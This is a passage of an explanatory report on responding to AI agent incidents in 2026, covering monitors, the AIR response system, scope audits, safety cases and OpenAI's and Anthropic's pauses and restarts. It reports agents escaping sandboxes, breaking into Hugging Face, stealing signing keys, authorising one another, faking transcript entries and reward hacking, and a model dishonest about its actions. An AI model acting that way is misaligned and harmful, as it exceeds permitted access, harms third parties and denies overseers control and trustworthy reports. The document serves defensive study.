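The 30-hour lead is also less impressive because agents first reached the internet on 8 July, about 76 hours before they extracted anything from Hugging Face. If the alert came close to 30 hours before the breach, agents had already been getting online for nearly two days. The 30 minutes are apparently counted from a later escape, on 9 July.

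OpenAI's post on the monitors, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026), also covers other forms of testing, including simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard. These can address some of the weaknesses of a replay, because testers can invent attacks that the monitors' designers have not seen.

A real case in September provides better evidence on speed, because the model was live and the responders did not know the answer in advance. The model, which was in training, exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. But this is only one case, and the model had already reached the internet when the alert came.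 It also doesn't show how many escapes the monitors missed.

### Automating the response inside the agent

Eighteen minutes is fast for a person, but an agent that acts every few seconds can take hundreds of actions in that time. *AIR* is designed to shorten the delay by putting incident response inside the agent's own execution loop. Its developers, Xiao, Sun and Chen, write rules with three parts: a trigger that names the tool that activates the rule, a check that describes the incident in ordinary language, and a remedy that lists what to do about it. For example, one rule applies whenever an agent runs Python code. It checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no others remain.

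After each use of a tool, the agent reviews the rules for that tool and inspects its surroundings. If a check finds an incident, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. At the supply company, a rule might apply to every supplier login and require an agent to log out if it had used a credential outside its approved list. After carrying out the remedy, the agent writes a second kind of rule, which blocks similar plans in later tasks before the agent acts on them.

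Xiao and colleagues tested the system on agents that write code, agents that operate a simulated household and agents that use a web browser, all running on GPT-5. They gave the agents risky tasks and counted only those in which an incident occurred. Added up over all categories of risk, the results were:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Followed by an effective new rule |
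|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that could be undone | 535 |
| Simulated household | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

A check took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and a remedy 11 to 26 seconds. On safe tasks, the household agent took 44% longer with the system than without it, and the browser agent took 40% longer.

These are good results, but the paper treats the harm as irreversible in 445 of the 567 coding incidents. *AIR* checks for an incident after each step, so if an agent posts a private file online, the check begins only after the file is posted. The new rule may prevent a second leak, but the file is still public.

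The tests also favoured the system, because the researchers wrote the rules from the datasets' own descriptions of the risks. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to about 85% for code agents and 89% for browser agents. Some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. An operator facing a new kind of incident may have no suitable rule.

The household and browser agents raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but the browser agent failed to complete 27 of its 35. Even if all 85 tasks are counted, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At a million tasks a day, that rate would interrupt 35,000 orders daily, because the agent abandons its task after each remedy. The supply company would need a much larger test before switching on such a system everywhere.

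The more serious problem is that *AIR* relies on the agent to judge its own conduct. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this can be less reliable on complex tasks, and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a separate checker. The July incident is a reason to use a separate checker even when the agent seems certain. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Under *AIR*, that same agent would have decided whether an incident had occurred. Xiao and colleagues also tested only single agents, so their results do not show how well *AIR* works when agents persuade one another.

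## Finding out what the incident affected

Once the supply company's agents have stopped, its investigators know of little beyond some strange logins. The agents may have entered other suppliers' systems, copied passwords, or left instructions where other agents will read them. The investigators must find out through a scope audit whether any of this happened before the operator can decide which units are safe to run. Dividing the audit into four inventories helps, because each needs different records.

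| Inventory | What staff list | Evidence they need | What they cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and accounts | Every machine, service and account that agents used, created or changed | Login records, a history of administrative changes, and the approved settings for comparison | That the changes they can see today are the only ones agents made |
| Credentials and stored files | Every password, key and token that agents could read, and every file they copied or left behind | Access logs from wherever the secrets were, and records of uploads and downloads | That a credential is still secret |
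| Models and their descendants | Every checkpoint that took part or trained under faulty conditions, and every model that came from one | A lineage record, the location of each copy, and the origin of training data | That they have stopped every affected model |
| Outside parties | Everyone whose systems, accounts or data agents touched | Records of outgoing traffic, and the other party's own logs | That an organisation is unaffected |

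A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the records would have shown a problem. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that agents corrupted a particular cell, and that complete logs would reveal this 95% of the time. If they search complete logs and find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%.

If half the logs are missing, and the evidence was equally likely to be in either half, the search would catch only 47.5% of cases. Finding nothing would then leave a chance of about 11.6%. With no logs at all, the chance stays at 20% however long the investigators look.

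### Systems and accounts

At OpenAI, the responders who restored the package store on 5 July found an unexplained administrator account. They also found that agents had created repositories, changed settings and installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the server. OpenAI's timeline records agents exchanging messages on a second package store from 17 June, so an audit of only one store would have been incomplete.

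A list of what is running now will also miss anything that is already gone. On 19 July, some programs and storage volumes that agents had created were deleted at 17:11, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. Only a history of changes could show that these had existed.

Sometimes the audit depends on a single kind of record. On 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software image (a packaged copy of a program that other computers can use to start it) in the store with their own version. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other workload had loaded the false image. That finding is reassuring only if the store recorded every download. If the records had gaps, OpenAI would have to count every workload that might have loaded the image as possibly affected.

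### Leftover credentials and files

The package store also shows why a rebuilt server isn't necessarily clean. On 13 July, a week after the rebuild, agents stole the new store's signing key, which the store uses to mark an administrator's pass as genuine. Anyone with the key can make new passes.

Agents had left signing material, the means to decrypt it, and pass-making code in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different internal model, found these files and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI points out that they did not need to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could make a new pass at any time. A scan for malicious programs might therefore have found nothing while the agents could still get into the store. Deleting the administrator accounts would not have been enough either.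 To shut such agents out, the operator has to replace the signing key, so that the store rejects every pass made with the old one, and remove the leftover files.

Other credentials can stay valid long after an incident. On 9 July, agents obtained one-year access tokens from the store. An operator that keeps such a server in use and checks only the list of user accounts could easily overlook the tokens.

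The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included the store's master keys and credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring. Without an access log showing which secrets the agents had read, an operator would have to replace every secret they could have reached. The operator should also compare the monitoring data with a separate record, since agents with the sensor credentials might have been able to interfere with the sensors.

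Staff need to look for files copied into their own systems as well as files copied out. On 12 July, agents copied a private 731 MB dataset from a Hugging Face user's account to a rented computing environment they had taken over, and a few hours later they copied it to OpenAI's research environment.

### The model family

A model can retain harmful behavior it learned before the clean-up, even if the server it runs on is now clean. The research model behind most of the July attack was one of several that OpenAI began training in May and June, when agents were using the first message board.

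Training had rewarded some of the conduct that caused the incident. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. The inventory should therefore include every model trained during the affected period, even if none of its agents took part in the attack.

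OpenAI withdrew the model's whole family in several steps. By 23 July, staff had reported all workloads involving the family shut down, and the company had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, which had carried little traffic. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys that protect them.

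The last checkpoint remained in service for six days after its model family had supposedly been shut down. Staff may have missed it because it had little traffic, and a search of busy workloads finds the copies that people use most. A complete lineage record would also include copies that nobody had used for months.

The agents that reused the signing material on 19 July ran on a model that, according to OpenAI, belonged to the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later phase of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Because of this difference, Astra might not have done the same, but the family connection is a good reason to test it for this behaviour.

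### How a fault can reach a descendant

A model trained further from a faulty checkpoint starts with the faulty weights. It probably has the fault too, unless the extra training happened to remove it, so stopping derivative models was sensible. It is less clear what to do about a model that only learned from the faulty model's outputs. Engineers could remove every example of an agent breaking into a server from those outputs, but research on *subliminal learning* suggests that this might not be enough.

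Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea of subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their design. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They train a "student" model on these sequences, which never mention cats. The student sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

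Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) showed it in Gemma-3-4B-it. But Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student came from different base models. The lineage record therefore helps investigators decide which students to examine first, since a student that shares a base model with the faulty teacher is more likely to pick up a hidden trait.

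The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that takes little compute because it adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. If this is correct, a student model may be at less risk when engineers train all of its weights. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service adjusts them, so the paper concentrates on models with public weights.

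A fondness for cats is also very different from a tendency to break into servers. These experiments give an operator reason to list and test models that learned from a faulty model's outputs, but the evidence seems too weak to justify shutting all those models down. Ordinary imitation is probably the greater danger, because training data may include examples of successful break-ins that nobody removed. If the operator has no record of which model produced which training data, it can't tell which student models to test. OpenAI now plans to evaluate internal models that serve as teachers and to filter machine-generated data more strictly.

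### What METR and Redwood could reconstruct

Investigators need transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions to learn what the agents did and why, because lineage records don't show this. The main outside reconstruction of the July attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

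The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the part of the package store that agents had used as their main message board. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders. Roughly 1.2 million of them had names beginning with the letters agents used to mark their messages, and these fitted together into more than 70,000 messages and files. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI, in its own account, puts more weight on agents looking for answers.

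The selection of transcripts affected what the investigators could learn. OpenAI picked the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to leave out agents that used the board and did nothing worse. On the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, from a search for any contact with the board. To check how complete the records were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If the missing activity was spread evenly, up to 7,000 messages and files have no matching action. Any operator can use this check instead of assuming that an export is complete.

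Agents had also faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that might have let them alter it, though METR thought significant changes were unlikely.

The investigators could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in credits. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time. In one case it described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. Giving a sample of the same transcripts to another developer's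 model would be a reasonable check.

METR's investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had withdrawn access to it, even for its own researchers. The quarantine made the model safer to keep but prevented experiments to test whether it would do the same again. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. METR also did not examine whether the model might have produced training data for other models.

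METR and Redwood provide good evidence of how the agents behaved during roughly one week, but they did not check OpenAI's inventories of systems, credentials or descendants. OpenAI (2026) said in a July update that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike were helping to validate its account of what the agents did and how this affected third parties. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, so its check was less independent than one by an investigator OpenAI had not hired.

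### Outside parties and the wider review

An operator may have to warn people who have never heard of it. In July, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. Modal confirmed that its platform was intact, so the customer had more to investigate than Modal did. Agents also used Hugging Face passwords that other people had unknowingly leaked. If an operator listed only the companies whose servers agents broke into, it would miss the customer and the owners of the passwords.

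The operator's traffic records can show which outside computers its agents contacted, but often not what they changed there. Records kept by the owners of those computers may show the changes. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that OpenAI's agents had been using. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history.

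Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. During those weeks, an outside party that relied only on OpenAI for information would not have known about it.

OpenAI has since searched much more widely. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), the review covers about 50 petabytes of records, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI expected the work to take months. At $500,000 a day, 90 days would cost $45 million, which few operators could afford.

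By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It found that agents had, among other things, got around access restrictions, used exposed credentials and turned public web pages into message boards. In June, one agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal, but OpenAI did not tell the authorities until September.

TechSpot explains that OpenAI also notifies an organisation when it cannot tell whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public, so some notices may not represent breaches. There may also be affected organisations that OpenAI had not identified, since the review was continuing and the AI systems may have missed cases. OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

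### Units of unknown status

Even after a long audit, staff will be unable to tell whether some units were affected. The safest general rule is to treat these units as affected until there is positive evidence that they are clean. Finding no problem should count as evidence only if the records were complete enough to have shown one.

This rule is easy to apply to credentials, because replacing a password that nobody stole usually causes only a short interruption. It is also manageable for servers, which staff can rebuild from clean software. Losing a model is a much greater loss, since a suspect checkpoint may represent months of training, so the operator should isolate and test it before deciding whether to destroy it. Applying the rule to outside parties means sending them a notice that admits the uncertainty, as OpenAI's practice suggests. Recipients could start to ignore these notices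 if too many are vague, so each one should state what the agents did and what the operator doesn't know.

Suppose the supply company has lost the logs for two of its 20 cells. Stopping both would halt 100,000 tasks a day. If the only doubt is about supplier logins, the company can withdraw the supplier login tool instead, which would halt 30,000 tasks a day. If agents in those cells may also have corrupted memory, the company must also stop them from writing to any shared service.

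Under this rule, anyone who can delete a unit's logs, including an agent, can put the unit out of service. Staff who want their service back also have a motive to clear it on weak evidence. Tamper-proof logs help prevent deletions, and someone outside the service team should decide the unit's status.

The cost of waiting can still be too high. If *p* is the chance that a cell is affected, *H* the harm from running it while affected, and *C* the cost of keeping it stopped, holding it is worthwhile when

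*p* × *H* > *C*.

With half the logs missing, *p* was 11.6% in the earlier example, so holding the cell makes sense if the possible harm is more than about nine times the loss from holding it. With complete logs and a clean search, the possible harm would have to be more than about 81 times that loss. For a cell that only reads stock lists, the ratio may well be below 81, and perhaps below nine. It is probably above nine for a cell whose agents can log in to suppliers' systems and whose corrupted files could reach the other 19 cells. However, a hospital that has no other way to order supplies would need its fallback in place before the operator stopped the cell.

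## Deciding which units may resume

By the end of the scope audit, the supply company can sort its units into those it believes are clean, those the incident touched and those it can't classify. It still has to decide what each may do. A resumption condition sets the standard before the evidence arrives, so that a team under pressure from customers can't quietly lower it. Suppose the company wants to bring back a job in cell 7 that logs in to suppliers' websites to repeat earlier orders. Its condition has five parts:

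- **Unit:** the repeat-order job in cell 7, with one named version of the model and its present tools.
- **Permitted use:** repeat orders from 40 approved suppliers, with at most 2,000 logins a day.
- **Evidence:** a completed scope audit of the cell, 3,000 trial orders in a sandbox without an attempt to misuse a login, and a test of whether the tool gateway refuses unapproved credentials.
- **Decision:** the head of security and the chief engineer must both agree, and neither manages the job.
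- **Withdrawal:** permission ends if an agent tries an unapproved credential, if the logs have a gap, or after 30 days without renewal.

The company has to define the unit exactly, because engineers keep changing things during an outage. If they adjust the model in the second week, the first week's tests were run on a different unit. The limit on use matters too, because evidence about repeat orders is of little use in judging agents that open new supplier accounts.

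A condition such as "when the team is confident that it has fixed the problem" settles almost none of this. OpenAI's failed restart on 7 July followed a repair of the known weaknesses, but that repair did not show whether agents could get out another way.

### Organising the evidence in a safety case

The listed evidence must also come with a safety case, which is an argument for why that evidence is enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development too, including training and fine-tuning, so a training run may need a safety case before the model has any users.

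A safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. If a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong, staff can see which claims depended on it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

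The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the technical guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the tests, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block the run if crossed. For containment, they should have checkpoints from the run attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach. For monitoring, they should use a live system that can alert a person and pause the run, and store agents' transcripts where no one can alter them.

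Under the guidelines reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model has generated data or graded other models, which requires the lineage records that a scope audit uses.

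For the job in cell 7, the main claim might be that it can run for 30 days with little risk of an agent entering a supplier's system without authority. The company could support it with four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The incident left nothing harmful in the cell | Complete logs, new credentials and rebuilt servers | A file or token that the audit missed |
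| Agents rarely try to misuse a login | No attempts in 3,000 trial orders | Agents recognise the trial and behave better during it |
| The gateway refuses such attempts | It refused all 600 unapproved logins in a test | Agents try something the testers did not |
| Staff can stop the job before serious harm | In a drill, staff stopped it within 20 minutes | The monitor misses a real case, or nobody responds |

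The absence of attempts in 3,000 trials doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. At 95% confidence, it could be as high as about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, which would mean two attempts a day at 2,000 logins. By the same rule, the gateway could let through up to 3 in 600 attempts, or 0.5%. If both rates are at these upper limits, the expected number of successful misuses is

2,000 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.01 a day.

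Over 30 days, this gives about a 26% chance of at least one, which the company might reasonably consider too high. More trial orders would take time, because an agent has to complete each one. But the gateway is ordinary software, so the company can test it quickly. If the gateway refused 6,000 unapproved logins instead of 600, the chance would fall to about 3%.

This calculation assumes that the gateway stops real attempts as well as it stops test ones. That is optimistic if agents look for weaknesses and share what works, as they did in July. The company should therefore treat 3% as an estimate that depends on how realistic the gateway test was. It should still require the drill, which covers cases where the gateway fails.

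A safety case also has to control what runs, so OpenAI enforces its safety cases through Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system, and that the model monitoring a training run can order a stop through Control Room. Without such checks, a researcher could bypass the safety case by starting an unapproved job.

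### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI stopped and restarted several kinds of work between July and October 2026:

| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed | What OpenAI did first |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier inference in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | In parts, from soon after the July incident | Built a more limited route for running code, then reviewed each workload |
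| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | After two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its research environments, and extended monitoring |
| Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | 28 August | Ran smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after the September breach | 1 October | Fixed weaknesses found in red-teaming, and improved monitoring and shutdown |

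OpenAI put safety and alignment workloads at the front of the queue, which makes sense because they can produce the evidence that other workloads need. But safety work can also be risky, since the July attack came from agents in a cyber evaluation. Safety workloads therefore still had to meet the security requirements, and OpenAI required its strictest security for all cyber-related workloads and those involving Astra.

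The two-week pause gave OpenAI time to extend its monitoring. It had previously focused on the workloads it considered riskiest, which were internal use of frontier models and frontier training runs, and had not monitored all training and inference that used tools. OpenAI says the new security standards caused great cost and delays.

Holding the largest run while testing smaller ones is a sensible precaution, since a small run that misbehaves is easier to stop. But if new behaviour can appear at each level of capability, as OpenAI suggests, a small run behaving well is only limited evidence that a larger one will too. The operator would still need to check the large run at intervals and be ready to stop it.

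Four days after that run resumed, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack many kinds of well-defended targets largely on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI had begun tightening its controls in August, when it could not yet rule out that Astra had reached this level. Waiting for certainty would have meant testing a potentially dangerous model under weaker controls.

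On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* places the breach on 2 September, whereas OpenAI gives 20 September. The later date fits OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. If the breach had happened on 2 September, OpenAI would have waited 18 days before pausing, which is hard to reconcile with a review that started within minutes.

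In safety-case terms, the September breach contradicted the claim that the network would contain the model, but supported the claim that monitoring would detect an escape. Pausing the affected run alone might have been enough if the error existed only there. But other frontier runs could have had similar weaknesses, so OpenAI had good reason to pause more runs while it checked.

By the time training resumed, OpenAI had also removed live internet access. This seems a better condition for resuming than more evidence that the models would use the internet responsibly, because compliance is easier to check. OpenAI still had to show that its isolation worked, but any contact with the live internet was now a clear violation.

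OpenAI explained the restart publicly on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then, training had been running for three weeks, so outsiders could assess the evidence only after the decision.

### Anthropic's partial restart

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divided its work differently. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during cyber evaluations. The models lacked their usual cyber safeguards, and a mistake in a third party's test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes which activities had resumed and which had not.

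Internal cyber evaluations stopped only briefly. Before they resumed, Anthropic added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and searched recent transcripts for escapes.

External cyber evaluations of unreleased models resumed under conditions that Anthropic asked its partners to accept:

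- The test runs in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and the partner checks the configuration before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape while staff supervise it closely, and must stop and report if it succeeds.
- The partner confirms that the task has a solution.
- Every prompt states what the model may do and which systems it may reach.
- A monitor ends the run if the model goes outside that scope.

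The task needs to be solvable, which is easy to overlook. Anthropic notes that agents often look for other ways to succeed when a target is offline or a task is impossible. OpenAI's July agents likewise searched elsewhere for answers to problems they couldn't solve. Anthropic also recommends telling a model that it should not access the internet, not that it has no access. The claim of no access may be false, and a model that believes it may mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

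Anthropic's units for reinforcement learning were individual training environments, each with its own tasks, tools and scoring. It paused the higher-risk ones for several weeks and added a version of the classifier designed so that training wouldn't teach models to evade it. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were waiting for manual review, and others needed an updated classifier. Anthropic doesn't say how many were still on hold, so it is difficult to judge how much risk or work remained.

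Dividing training by environment lets a developer remove a faulty task while other training continues. Removing the task may also address a cause of misbehaviour. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It had misbehaved less before this training. The experiment supports reviewing environments before restarting them, although Anthropic cautions that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

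Anthropic had tried such a review in April, when it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before another training run. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A resumption condition needs similar criteria, because requiring every warning to be cleared does little if reviewers can clear them without good reason.

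The company applied the same principle to its staff during a security effort that began that spring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set strict criteria for each team to meet before its members could return to their previous jobs. Most teams had met them by early summer.

### A limited return and a cancelled release

A unit can resume only part of its earlier work. OpenAI withdrew its model for long-running tasks from internal use, then brought it back with limited access. According to OpenAI, persistence helps such models solve difficult problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

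OpenAI based its new evaluations on the failures that had led to the withdrawal. Such tests should be required after any incident, since a repaired model ought at least to pass them. But a model might pass because engineers have trained it to avoid those particular failures, and it could still fail in other ways. The test is more convincing if staff withhold some cases from the engineers making the repair. Limited access also provides new evidence while putting fewer people at risk.

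OpenAI made a different decision about GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled its release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking users for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

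These were good reasons to withhold an agent from customers, who rely on its reports to know what it has done. They also show why an operator should compare a new model with the one it would replace. A model can improve on average and still become less honest, which a single overall score could hide.

OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models affected by the September pause. It hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and future versions of GPT-6, so the decision applied only to one trained version. New training could avoid the deception if it came from the later training, but if it came partly from the base model, the next version could have the same problem. OpenAI should therefore test that version for both regressions before release.

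### Research, internal use and release

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI divides the life of a model into three stages. A model needs a safety review to advance, and its risks and safeguards change at each stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated training and test environments | No live internet access, several layers of isolation, and monitoring |
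| Internal deployment | A wider part of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems | Alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers allow it to use | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment at scale |

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, at the research stage, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The same trigger would be useless during internal deployment, where employees may give the model access to the internet and the company's systems. At that stage, OpenAI watches for attempts to bypass restrictions, steal data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

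Internal deployment can be a larger step than it sounds. The model has fewer users than it would after release, but it loses much of the isolation that protected the company during research. A model that never escaped its training environment may simply have lacked an opportunity, so before internal deployment the operator needs evidence about how the model behaves with the tools and access that employees will give it.

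OpenAI's September guidelines don't fill this gap, because they cover only reinforcement learning. A complete set of resumption conditions needs a separate argument for each stage. At the supply company, a model might first handle invented orders, then help the company's own purchasing staff, and finally work for clients. Passing the test on invented orders would justify letting the model help staff, but not letting it work for clients.

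Stopping a model also works differently after release. Raj reports that OpenAI's systems for serving customers are more centralised than its research systems and could take down a deployed model before Control Room existed. But customers may depend on the model by then, so shutting it down can be more disruptive than stopping a research job, even if it is technically simple.

### Letting the operator judge its own evidence

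The weakness in all these decisions is that the operator writes the condition, produces the evidence and decides whether it is sufficient, while every day of delay costs it money. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*, but the company's leadership can approve or reject them. A board committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI's proposal to give several executives a veto is an improvement, since one doubtful reviewer can stop a run. How much it helps depends on whether they judge independently. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is

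0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

If they rely on the same misleading report, the chance could be close to 30%. Executives at the same company also share a commercial interest in restarting, so adding more of them would not solve the problem.

An operator can misjudge its own systems even when it is honest. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment as severe as its models displayed in the cyber incidents. In a follow-up letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the office argues that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. For many evaluations, Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of transcripts after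 the evaluations finished, so a rule that let units resume when there were no known incidents would have been far too easy to meet.

The Straits Times reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, found several new vulnerabilities at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Conditions for resuming a unit should require someone, preferably the people who found the fault, to repeat the original test after a repair.

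Operators have made decisions against their immediate commercial interests. OpenAI cancelled a release and stopped its most important training for 11 days. Anthropic kept some training environments on hold when it could have resumed them all. These cases show that internal judgement can work, but they are not a fair sample, because the public is less likely to hear about an unsafe run that managers approved and nobody later investigated.

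The operator also knows its systems better than an outsider, so it makes sense for its engineers to write the safety case. Independent experts can then look for errors in it. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for this kind of work with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations.

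Apollo's assignment resembles testing OpenAI's safety case. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says a team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If one claim fails, OpenAI can see which part of its case needs work.

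The assessors still depend on the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI before it publishes anything based only on conversations with employees, but it can say when OpenAI refuses. thezvi argues that the access falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. These assessments are a substantial improvement over relying on OpenAI's word, but they began six weeks after the October restart, too late to influence the decision to resume.

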